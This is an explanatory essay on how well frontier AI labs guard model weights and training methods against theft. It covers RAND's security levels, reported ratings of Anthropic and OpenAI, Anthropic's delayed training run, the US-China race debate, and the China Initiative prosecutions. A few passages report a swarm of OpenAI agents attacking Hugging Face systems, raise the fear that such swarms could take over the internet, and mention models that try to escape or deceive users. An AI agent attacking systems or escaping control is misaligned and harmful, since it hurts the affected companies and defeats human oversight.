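Anthropic and OpenAI can probably keep out most criminal hackers but not the most capable foreign intelligence services, according to security assessments that the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026. The assessments used a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024. The scale covers only the theft of model weights, so a company could score well on it and still lose its algorithmic secrets.

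### RAND's five Security Levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers a company at that level could probably stop, then lists the minimum measures the company would need. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
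| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive activity, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Tightly restricted access to weights, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, occasional integrity tests for staff, four layers |
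| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. To reach SL3, a company lets fewer people access the weights and has everyone else use the model through software that doesn't let them copy its files. This also hinders a hacker who has taken over an employee's computer. RAND mentions a USB cable that costs $180 and gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

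Leading state hackers have many zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about yet. RAND therefore advises companies, from SL4 upwards, not to rely on software alone at critical points. One hardware measure is confidential computing, in which a protected area of the chip shields the weights even while the model is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed it was the right next step, but it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Two years later, the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues still ranked it among the most important remaining tasks.

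Extra layers of security help because an attacker has to get through all of them. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a one in three chance of defeating each layer and the layers fail independently. The chance of reaching the weights is about 11 per cent with two layers, 1.2 per cent with four and 0.015 per cent with eight. The benefit is much smaller if one administrator's password opens several layers.

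### How RAND built the scale

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and asked experts to score how feasible each method of theft was for each group, from 1 (low) to 5. RAND then generally placed each countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks, and revised the lists with the experts over several rounds.

RAND's result is a structured summary of expert opinion and does not measure how often each defence works. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, who know the systems well but have an interest in what counts as adequate security. Six were government information security specialists, who are likely to know the most about state attacks but often cannot publish what they know.

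The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on the top two levels varied enormously. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a rating of "SL3" is a rough judgement.

A company with a good security rating can also lose its weights through a single gap. If it protects its main copy well but keeps another on a less secure server, a thief can steal that copy instead.

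### What the scale leaves out

RAND excluded model architecture, source code and training data from its study, along with sabotage and the misuse of ordinary customer access. It said it concentrated on weights because staff can use a model without being able to read its weights, while many researchers and engineers need to know the details of its design and can carry them out in their heads.

A cap on outgoing data can greatly slow the theft of a model's weights. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the developer limited the connection to 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take about 18.5 days.

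The delay is useful only if the developer notices the theft in time. In the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated, the median time between break-in and discovery was 122 days, long enough to copy the weights six times at the capped speed. The developer would have to lower the cap to about 1.5 megabits per second to make one copy take 122 days. It would also need to build the cap into hardware, as RAND recommends at SL4, because a hacker who controls the software could switch off a software cap.

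RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether a bandwidth cap would interfere with legitimate use. That depends on how many people use the model. If each answer streams at 50 tokens a second and each token is about four bytes, one answer needs 1,600 bits per second. A 10-megabit connection could then carry about 6,000 answers at once, which is plenty for a research team testing an unreleased model. A service giving a million answers at once would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief with full use of that connection could take the weights in under three hours.

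None of these caps would protect a training method that fits on two pages. Two pages of text is roughly 48,000 bits, which even the 10-megabit connection could send in about five milliseconds.

A mathematical discovery may be just as compact. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some forms of encryption, although officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. Such a discovery would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, and a company could reach a high Security Level without protecting it.

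The scale partly covers distillation. At SL3, RAND recommends limiting the number of requests from any one set of login details. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax got around such limits by spreading their requests over about 24,000 accounts.

The main way to protect a short secret is to tell fewer people. By July 2025 OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", under which employees could discuss a project only with colleagues cleared for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* gives the example of the o1 model, code-named Strawberry during development. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and introduced biometric checks. Tenting has a drawback, since a researcher stuck on a problem may never learn that someone in another team has solved it.

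### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

The Financial Times reported that both companies were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said this was well below what they would need against a state like China.

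RAND designed SL3 to stop disgruntled employees and industrial spies. If the rating is right, a company just below that level may be vulnerable to someone like Linwei Ding, as well as to foreign governments.

Anthropic had already conceded much of this in a risk report published in August 2026. It said its security was not enough to stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, so the admission is better evidence than an anonymous rating. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer had reached the required level of security. This may well be true, but Anthropic is poorly placed to know how secure its competitors are, and the claim makes its own position look more excusable.

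OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. This is consistent with the rating, since SL3 calls for two independent layers. Anthropic replied that defending the most powerful models against states was a matter of national security and required government help.

The Israeli news site ynet notes that the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

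### What the companies have promised

Both companies have published frameworks that tie their security to how dangerous their models are. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the company justified the change mainly on the grounds that the level of risk depends on what every frontier developer does. Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down.

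The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. According to Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page, the company describes how it protects weights in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, a California AI safety law.

Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has explicitly allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections (80,000 Hours, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, 2026). This makes some sense for theft, because guarding OpenAI's copy prevents less harm if a thief can easily get an equally capable model elsewhere. But if every company adopted the same exception, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

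Companies sometimes accept a delay to improve security. 80,000 Hours, which argues that voluntary restraint is not enough, reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests.

### What SL5 would demand

SL5 is RAND's proposed security standard for models whose theft would be a top priority for the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet meet it. RAND said only that a system that met SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

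The developer would have to keep the weights in the building on a network with no outside connection, except where the model was serving customers. RAND calls for heavy guarding, routine device inspections and rules that stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Computers also leak information through their power use, radio emissions and response times, so the developer would add random noise and make every answer take the same time.

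The developer would have to make the hardware and software itself or get them from an extremely reliable supplier. Engineers would formally verify key components, which means proving mathematically that a design does what it should. Encryption keys would have no recovery system, so losing a key would mean losing the data it encrypts.

Serving customers is the hardest part to secure, because a model that answers the public needs some link to the internet. RAND recommended developing something like a hardware security module, a sealed device that uses a secret key without revealing it. A version for AI would hold the weights and release only the model's answers. Gekker and colleagues still listed such a tamper-proof module as something for the field to design and build.

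Staff would work under constant supervision, and executives and people handling sensitive material would receive personal protection. RAND asks for safeguards equivalent to those for the US government's most closely held secrets, which would presumably include vetting staff as the government does. Security would take priority over keeping the service running, so if a model failed, engineers could not plug a laptop into the isolated network to find out why.

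RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the model weights, while others thought this neither feasible nor justified. Better interfaces would ease the problem by letting researchers run experiments without direct access.

The cost is hard to estimate precisely while developers still have to invent some of the equipment. RAND gives no price in the main chapters of its report, but warns that some of the work may take years. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, gives a similar timescale for secure data centres and supply chains, and points out that models improve within months. Gekker and colleagues want public money for measures that a company could not justify commercially.

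The delay could hurt a developer more than the cost of construction. American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A developer that stopped training for two years to build an SL5 data centre could lose that lead. If it kept training in its existing buildings, it would keep the lead but leave two years' worth of new models less well protected. For companies in a hurry, RAND advises starting the slowest SL5 measures while they are still completing the lower levels.

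### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). He added that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

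Some of the work resembles RAND's recommendations. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and replaced some outside software with its own. The company also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. Anthropic had already moved dozens of people to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100.

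These steps could bring Anthropic closer to SL3, or improve its security if it is already at that level, but six weeks is too short to rebuild data centres or develop new hardware. The Financial Times published the rating four days after the announcement, and it is unclear from accounts of the newspaper's report whether the assessors had considered the recent work.

Outsiders also cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It adds that Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and gave protection against weight theft as a reason. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier,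 Part 2* (2026) explains that independent evaluators now work inside Anthropic. They could confirm the dates if the company let them see and publish the schedule.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the group considered Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought it did not go far enough.

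Both could be right. Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over a competitor in six weeks, while the date when somebody builds a dangerous model barely changes, since other companies are still training and Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments. The group's estimate concerns the pace of AI progress, not the risk of theft. If it is accurate, Anthropic gained six weeks for security work while barely slowing AI progress overall, though it may have hurt its own position considerably.

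## How high should developers rank the threat?

A frontier developer has to divide its money and staff between stopping spies and other work, including making its models safe. The best-known case for putting state espionage first is *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He wrote that almost nothing else people did about AI safety or national competition would matter unless the labs fixed their security soon. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, shares much of his reasoning but concentrates on chips and distillation.

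The argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will bring great military and political power, so the United States and its allies need to stay ahead of the Chinese government.
2. Theft can erase their lead overnight, because the thief only has to copy a file or learn a method.
3. Whoever steals a model can run it without its developer's safeguards.
4. A lead gives developers time to make AI safe, but only if they can keep it.

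None of these premises depends on anyone's nationality or ancestry, which matters to the charge that raising the threat is racist. Even if all four are true, they show only that a theft would do great harm. To rank the threat, a developer must also estimate how likely a theft is, how far extra security would reduce that likelihood, and what else the same effort could achieve.

### Whether a lead matters

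Aschenbrenner expected AI to pass human ability within the decade, and thought a lead of even a few months could then be decisive in war. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the assumptions behind this timetable needed more scrutiny. If AGI comes later, developers will have longer to prepare, but the most secure hardware will still take years to build.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which abilities it should lead in, by how much and for how long. He also doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination, since manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too.

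The most concrete reply concerns hacking. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that if the best model can break through any defence run by a weaker one, its owner could attack a rival's banks while using the same model to protect its own. Even if AI instead favours defenders, by finding flaws before attackers do, a head start is useful. When Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025.

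Encryption is another example. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in early December 2026, US agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption. Defenders need time to switch before an attacker learns to break the old forms, so a few months could matter a great deal.

### What a theft would be worth

A thief can gain no more than the American lead, which is short for released models. Raschka (2026) compared models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using an index that puts old and new scores on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. A Chinese company that stole the best public American model that day would have gained about three months.

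This estimate is rough. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. Other methods give larger gaps. Mozilla put it at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. But Anthropic says Chinese labs have begun withholding their best models, so China may be closer than its open-weight models suggest.

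A thief gains more from stealing a model before its release than after, because the developer would otherwise have kept it private for longer. Noahpinion reports that Anthropic finished training the original Mythos in January 2026 and previewed it in April. In August Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 model had slightly outscored Mythos 5 at finding software flaws. On that skill, a thief would have gained about four months by taking Mythos in April, or about seven by taking it in January. The gain would have been larger for writing working attacks, because GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on a test of that skill and Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent.

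Holding a model back for safety makes it more valuable to steal, so a developer that delays a release has more reason to guard the weights. Using Raschka's figure, a model kept private for six months is worth about nine months to someone who steals it on the day training ends. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

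The value of stolen methods is harder to estimate. In March 2025 Amodei said that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code, according to the Romanian site TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*. Aschenbrenner thought American methods could help China as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. He assumed that methods improve about tenfold every two years, so an advantage that large would take two to four years to build. At that pace, if Chinese methods are only three months behind, stealing all the American ones would help about as much as having 1.3 times as many chips.

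A single breakthrough could be worth far more than that average, but the advantage lasts only until the thief would have learned the method some other way. A method that halves the compute needed for training has the same effect as doubling the thief's chips, but if another lab publishes it three months after the theft, the thief gains only three months' use.

Stolen weights are less useful to a thief who is short of chips, though how much less depends on the purpose. Mozilla's set-up for running Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, uses 64 or more AI chips. An intelligence service could presumably get that many, and a few copies of a model might be enough to plan break-ins. Aschenbrenner's worst case, in which China steals a model that can do AI research and uses it to build superintelligence, would require many more chips.

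If China stole an American model, both countries would have the same model on the day of the theft, but the country with more computing power could run more copies of it. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If research progressed in proportion to the number of copies running, the Chinese copies would need about 11 months to do what the American copies did in one, and the American lead would start to grow again.

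### What Chinese labs can do without stealing

Anthropic says that Chinese labs have world-class talent and that a shortage of computing power holds them back. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. That is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's view that leaked methods matter more than export controls.

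Chinese companies have also made advances of their own. In an early 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei said DeepSeek's work contained some important innovations. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz attributed many of that model's gains to its large size.

A shortage of chips can be a reason to steal. Anthropic describes better algorithms as a multiplier of computing power, and points out that finding them takes many experiments, which need chips. A developer that steals the algorithms can skip those experiments. If export controls work, stealing methods becomes one of the few quick ways left for a Chinese developer to catch up.

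Methods also spread without spies, through papers, gossip and job changes. Aschenbrenner complained that people talked about secrets at San Francisco parties, and friends told him that ByteDance had tried to recruit almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper. Expensive security does little good if secrets will get out anyway. He replied that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, and that perhaps only dozens of people at a lab needed the details of any one breakthrough. He added that trading firms protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. That comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because foreign intelligence services are unlikely to make trading firms their first priority.

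Employees who change jobs probably take fewer secrets to China than the well-known cases suggest. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still there. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do and can offer less computing power for experiments.

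The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code. Distillation is weak evidence against this, because Alibaba would hardly have needed to distil Claude on such a scale if it already had Anthropic's models and methods. But an intelligence service might not share what it steals with Alibaba. For the same reason, Coxon could be right that there are spies in the labs even if Chinese companies have gained little from them.

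### Running a model without its safeguards

Chinese companies already publish strong models whose safeguards anyone can remove, so stealing a US model to run it without safeguards adds less to what an attacker can do. The safeguards on Chinese models are also often weak. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

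A theft therefore adds only the dangerous abilities that open-weight models lack, which were considerable in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government test in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in widely used browser software. The best closed models could run any code they chose in about 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 could do so in none. Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3 a month later suggest that such gaps can close quickly.

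Aschenbrenner also warns about thieves other than China. Even if China would soon have matched a stolen model, terrorists or North Korea might do more damage with it, so the three-month figure understates the harm if the weights spread further.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, but one or two months would leave none. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. It says a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

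*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing AI development, but warns that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. If every American lab paused for six weeks and China's labs did not, the lead in released models would fall from 93 days to 51, based on Raschka's figures, and a theft could then eliminate the rest.

The most serious problem with this reasoning, which Qian raises, is that the United States may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, getting ahead first becomes a permanent reason not to regulate. Better security wouldn't solve this, because it protects a lead without making anyone use it for safety. Developers could answer this objection by saying in advance how large a lead they need and how they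 would use the time it gave them.

Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. But if a lab slows down alone, an American rival may overtake it long before a Chinese one catches up.

Developers have to divide their effort between espionage and other dangers. Amodei gives two main reasons for slowing down: AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. He fears that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Neither danger depends on theft, so a lab with perfect security against China could still lose control of its own model.

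Much of the work overlaps, however. Isolating computers, limiting access to weights and monitoring what leaves the network all hinder both spies and models that try to escape. These measures should come first, since they are worth taking whichever danger is greater. Developers have to choose between the dangers only when a measure helps with just one. For example, an expert who spends a month looking for hidden recorders doesn't help explain why a model deceives its users.

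### What secrecy costs

Some researchers object that strict security would slow American labs too much. Aschenbrenner replied that working at 90 per cent speed and keeping a lead is better than working at full speed and having everything stolen. That is true if working at full speed guarantees theft, but more often a developer has to weigh a definite delay against the risk of theft.

Security measures that slow development by 10 per cent lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. To make up for that, they would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by 40 percentage points if a theft would shorten the developer's lead by three months, or by about 17 points if it would shorten the lead by seven months, as with Mythos in January. Including the harm from removed safeguards and from other thieves would strengthen the case for security. On these figures, developers should probably save the most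 disruptive measures for unreleased models and unpublished methods. Precautions that barely slow development are easy to justify, especially when Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly not yet fully protected even against industrial spies.

Aschenbrenner's favourite example of useful secrecy is from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. In Germany, Walther Bothe's faulty measurements led him to conclude that graphite would not work. With no American result to check against, the German nuclear project turned to heavy water, a choice Aschenbrenner believes doomed it.

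The story also shows how secrecy can let mistakes survive. Nobody who knew better was able to correct Bothe. Similarly, a lab that hides its methods is less likely to hear from outsiders that its safety tests are flawed. Amodei wants every company to let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has done, which would restore some of that scrutiny. Each evaluator would be another insider a spy could recruit, but a small team is much easier to protect than a published paper.

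### Whether talk of a race makes one

Warnings about China may cause the race they describe. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Deogin (2024) argues that treating AI as a national security issue makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. On this view, if each government expects the other to race, both cut corners, and neither treats losing control of AI as a shared problem.

There is some evidence that rivalry with China makes it harder to slow AI development and cooperate on safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". When Amodei published an essay calling for both slower development and tighter chip controls, China's state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the same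 report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power.

Rivalry has not ruled out cooperation. Amodei welcomed White House steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Noahpinion argues that Beijing is more likely to agree to safety rules if the United States is comfortably ahead. That may be right, but a country that is falling behind could also refuse rules that would keep it behind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests giving countries a reason to join an agreement by making access to advanced chips depend on accepting international inspection.

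Securing a lab is much less provocative than announcing an AI race. Better security takes nothing from China that it has a right to, and a developer can improve its security without mentioning China. If anything, a developer that trusts its security has less reason to rush. The objection about fueling an AI race therefore applies mainly to rhetoric and to measures meant to hold China back, and only weakly to security itself.

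### Who gains from the warnings

American labs would make more money if governments restricted their Chinese rivals. Tom's Hardware reports that a Z.ai model scored nearly as well as two Anthropic models on a programming test at less than a fifth of the cost. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about the risks of cheaper Chinese models in July 2026, and that one OpenAI executive foresaw a "dystopian hellscape". Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that developers publicise the dangers of their own models partly because they need to raise enormous sums.

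The companies that want Chinese models to stay available have commercial interests too. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models. Replit, which builds its services on other companies' models, would welcome the pressure Chinese models put on prices.

Anthropic's position is more mixed than self-interest alone would predict. Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models as protectionist and ineffective, but he wants limits on chip exports and distillation, which would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. In early 2025 he denied that export controls were a way to avoid competition. Later that year Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned from China, wherever they are based, which presumably lost it some customers.

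A motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, not to reject it. If Anthropic would warn about theft whether or not any was happening, its warnings alone give outsiders very little evidence of theft, but they are not evidence against it either. Similarly, an allegation's political usefulness does not show that anyone made it up. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), from a Georgetown University research centre, makes the same point about the allegations concerning Nvidia's chief executive.

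A company's warning is more credible when giving it could hurt the company. Anthropic risks little by calling for limits on Chinese rivals, whereas admitting weaknesses in its own security could worry customers. Evidence from outside the companies, such as the trial of Linwei Ding, is more trustworthy than either kind of statement.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Evidence could settle many of these disputes. Researchers can measure how far behind Chinese models are and how quickly the gap changes when chips become scarcer. A developer could record how much a security measure slows its staff. It is much harder to test whether Beijing would cooperate more readily with a rival that was further ahead, though that is also a factual question.

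People who agreed on all these facts could still rank the threat differently. Anthropic thinks democracies must lead in AI because it fears the Chinese Communist Party would use it to automate repression. Deogin gives more weight to dangers that threaten all of humanity, whoever builds the technology. Someone who cares most about open science will accept a greater risk of theft than someone who cares most about military strength.

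An American lead is also worth less to people who cannot rely on sharing its benefits. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

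## What past espionage enforcement did to people of Chinese descent

From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. Prosecutors won some convictions under it, but they also charged scientists of Chinese descent on evidence that did not hold up. That record helps explain why some people hear prejudice in warnings about Chinese spies.

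The distrust predates the programme. In 2000 prosecutors dropped all but one charge against Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked on nuclear weapons, after holding him in solitary confinement. Lee pleaded guilty to the remaining charge, and the judge publicly apologised for how the government had treated him. In 2015 prosecutors accused Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, of sharing sensitive technology with China, then dropped the case. In a foreword to *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (Kim, 2017), Frank Wu described Xi and another cleared scientist as "Wen Ho Lee 2.0". At the time, Wu chaired the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans.

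### From trade secrets to grant forms

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018, according to Skadden's *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022). The department said it would pursue trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. But prosecutors also began charging academics with hiding ties to China, typically by leaving Chinese positions or funding off US research grant applications.

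Lying to the government on such a form can carry five years in prison, but it is a different offence from theft. Most university scientists have few secrets to pass on because they build their careers by publishing. Kim (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, examined cases under the law that covers both economic espionage and ordinary trade secret theft. Only 3 per cent involved alleged theft from an academic or government research institution.

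The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a naturalised US citizen and former head of mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Agents arrested Chen in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of fraud for concealing links to China from a US funding agency. Andrew Lelling, then the US attorney for Massachusetts, said the allegations implied that the case "was not just about greed, but about loyalty to China". Prosecutors did not need to prove disloyalty to convict someone of grant fraud. *What We Know—and Know We Don’t Know—About Economic Espionage and Being ‘Chinese’* (Lewis, 2021) criticises language like Lelling's for suggesting a general threat from China rather than judging one person's conduct.

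Chen's laboratory closed and his research group broke up. A year after the arrest, prosecutors dropped every charge and admitted they could no longer meet their burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* (2022). "I know I will never be the same Gang Chen again," Chen said afterwards.

Anming Hu, a Chinese Canadian engineer at the University of Tennessee, went to trial on charges that he hid his work for a Chinese university from NASA, which funded some of his research. The first jury could not agree on a verdict, and in July 2021 the Justice Department asked to try him again. The judge acquitted him that September because prosecutors had not shown that he misled NASA (Samson 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*).

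Guo (2021) covered Kim's study for *MIT Technology Review*. That December, Guo and two colleagues published their own database of China Initiative cases. They counted 77 cases and more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. Many of the other cases were still open, often because the defendant was abroad and out of reach, so the lack of a conviction did not always mean that a defendant had been cleared.

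Academics were a minority of these defendants. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) write in *Caught in the Crossfire* that the programme mostly targeted university scientists, but they put the number charged at about two dozen, roughly a sixth of the defendants in the database. The academic cases drew attention partly because other scientists had filled in the same forms.

Many more scientists were investigated without being charged. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, began asking universities about grant holders who might have failed to disclose foreign support. By July 2021 these inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists, about 90 per cent of them over links to China. Some lost their funding or their jobs. Samson reports that Jane Wu, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, took her own life in July 2024 after a long investigation.

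At least one leader of the programme wanted researchers to worry. Lelling, who sat on its steering committee, welcomed the effect of the NIH's letters, saying "you want a little bit of fear out there". When someone asked whether the programme would have a chilling effect on collaboration with Chinese institutions, he replied, "Yes, it will."

### Why the Justice Department ended the programme

On 23 February 2022 Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, announced the end of the China Initiative after a review lasting a few months. Olsen (2022) said in *Countering Nation-State Threats* that grouping cases under China's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China, or viewed people with family or ethnic ties to China differently. He had also heard from scientists that the grant cases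 were damaging American research. He wanted a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

WorldECR's *DoJ drops China Initiative which ‘fuelled intolerance’* (2022) reports that Olsen blamed the programme's focus on one country for "bias and misperceptions". In the speech, however, he conceded only that there was a perception of bias, and said he believed that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions.

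Olsen's statement is a senior official's opinion, based on access to files that outsiders have not seen. It does not prove that the department investigated itself and found no racial bias, though some defenders of the programme might treat it that way. Olsen described the review as forward-looking and said its key question was whether the programme still served the department's needs. He presented no comparison of how prosecutors had treated suspects of different backgrounds.

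He also changed how the department handled academic cases. His division would supervise these cases and consider whether a scientist had meant to deceive, whether the information omitted from a form mattered, and whether the case had any bearing on national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected their forms would be less likely to face prosecution. The Chen and Hu cases might well have ended sooner under these rules.

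### The case for the programme

Olsen agreed with the programme's defenders about the threat. He endorsed the FBI director's judgement that threats from the Chinese government were "more brazen [and] more damaging than ever before". He also said that prosecutors had recently brought four espionage cases involving China, and that Chinese agents had stolen semiconductor technology and specially developed seeds, among other things.

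The programme also had successes in court. The Michigan Star's *DOJ Kills the China Initiative, Kowtowing to a Chinese-American Group*, which strongly opposed the closure, points to eight successful cases from 2021 on the department's website. It also cites Charles Lieber, a Harvard nanotechnology professor whom a jury convicted of lying about his links to China and breaking tax law. Lieber is not of Chinese descent, so prosecutors did not pursue only people who were, but one such case is little evidence of how they treated the other defendants.

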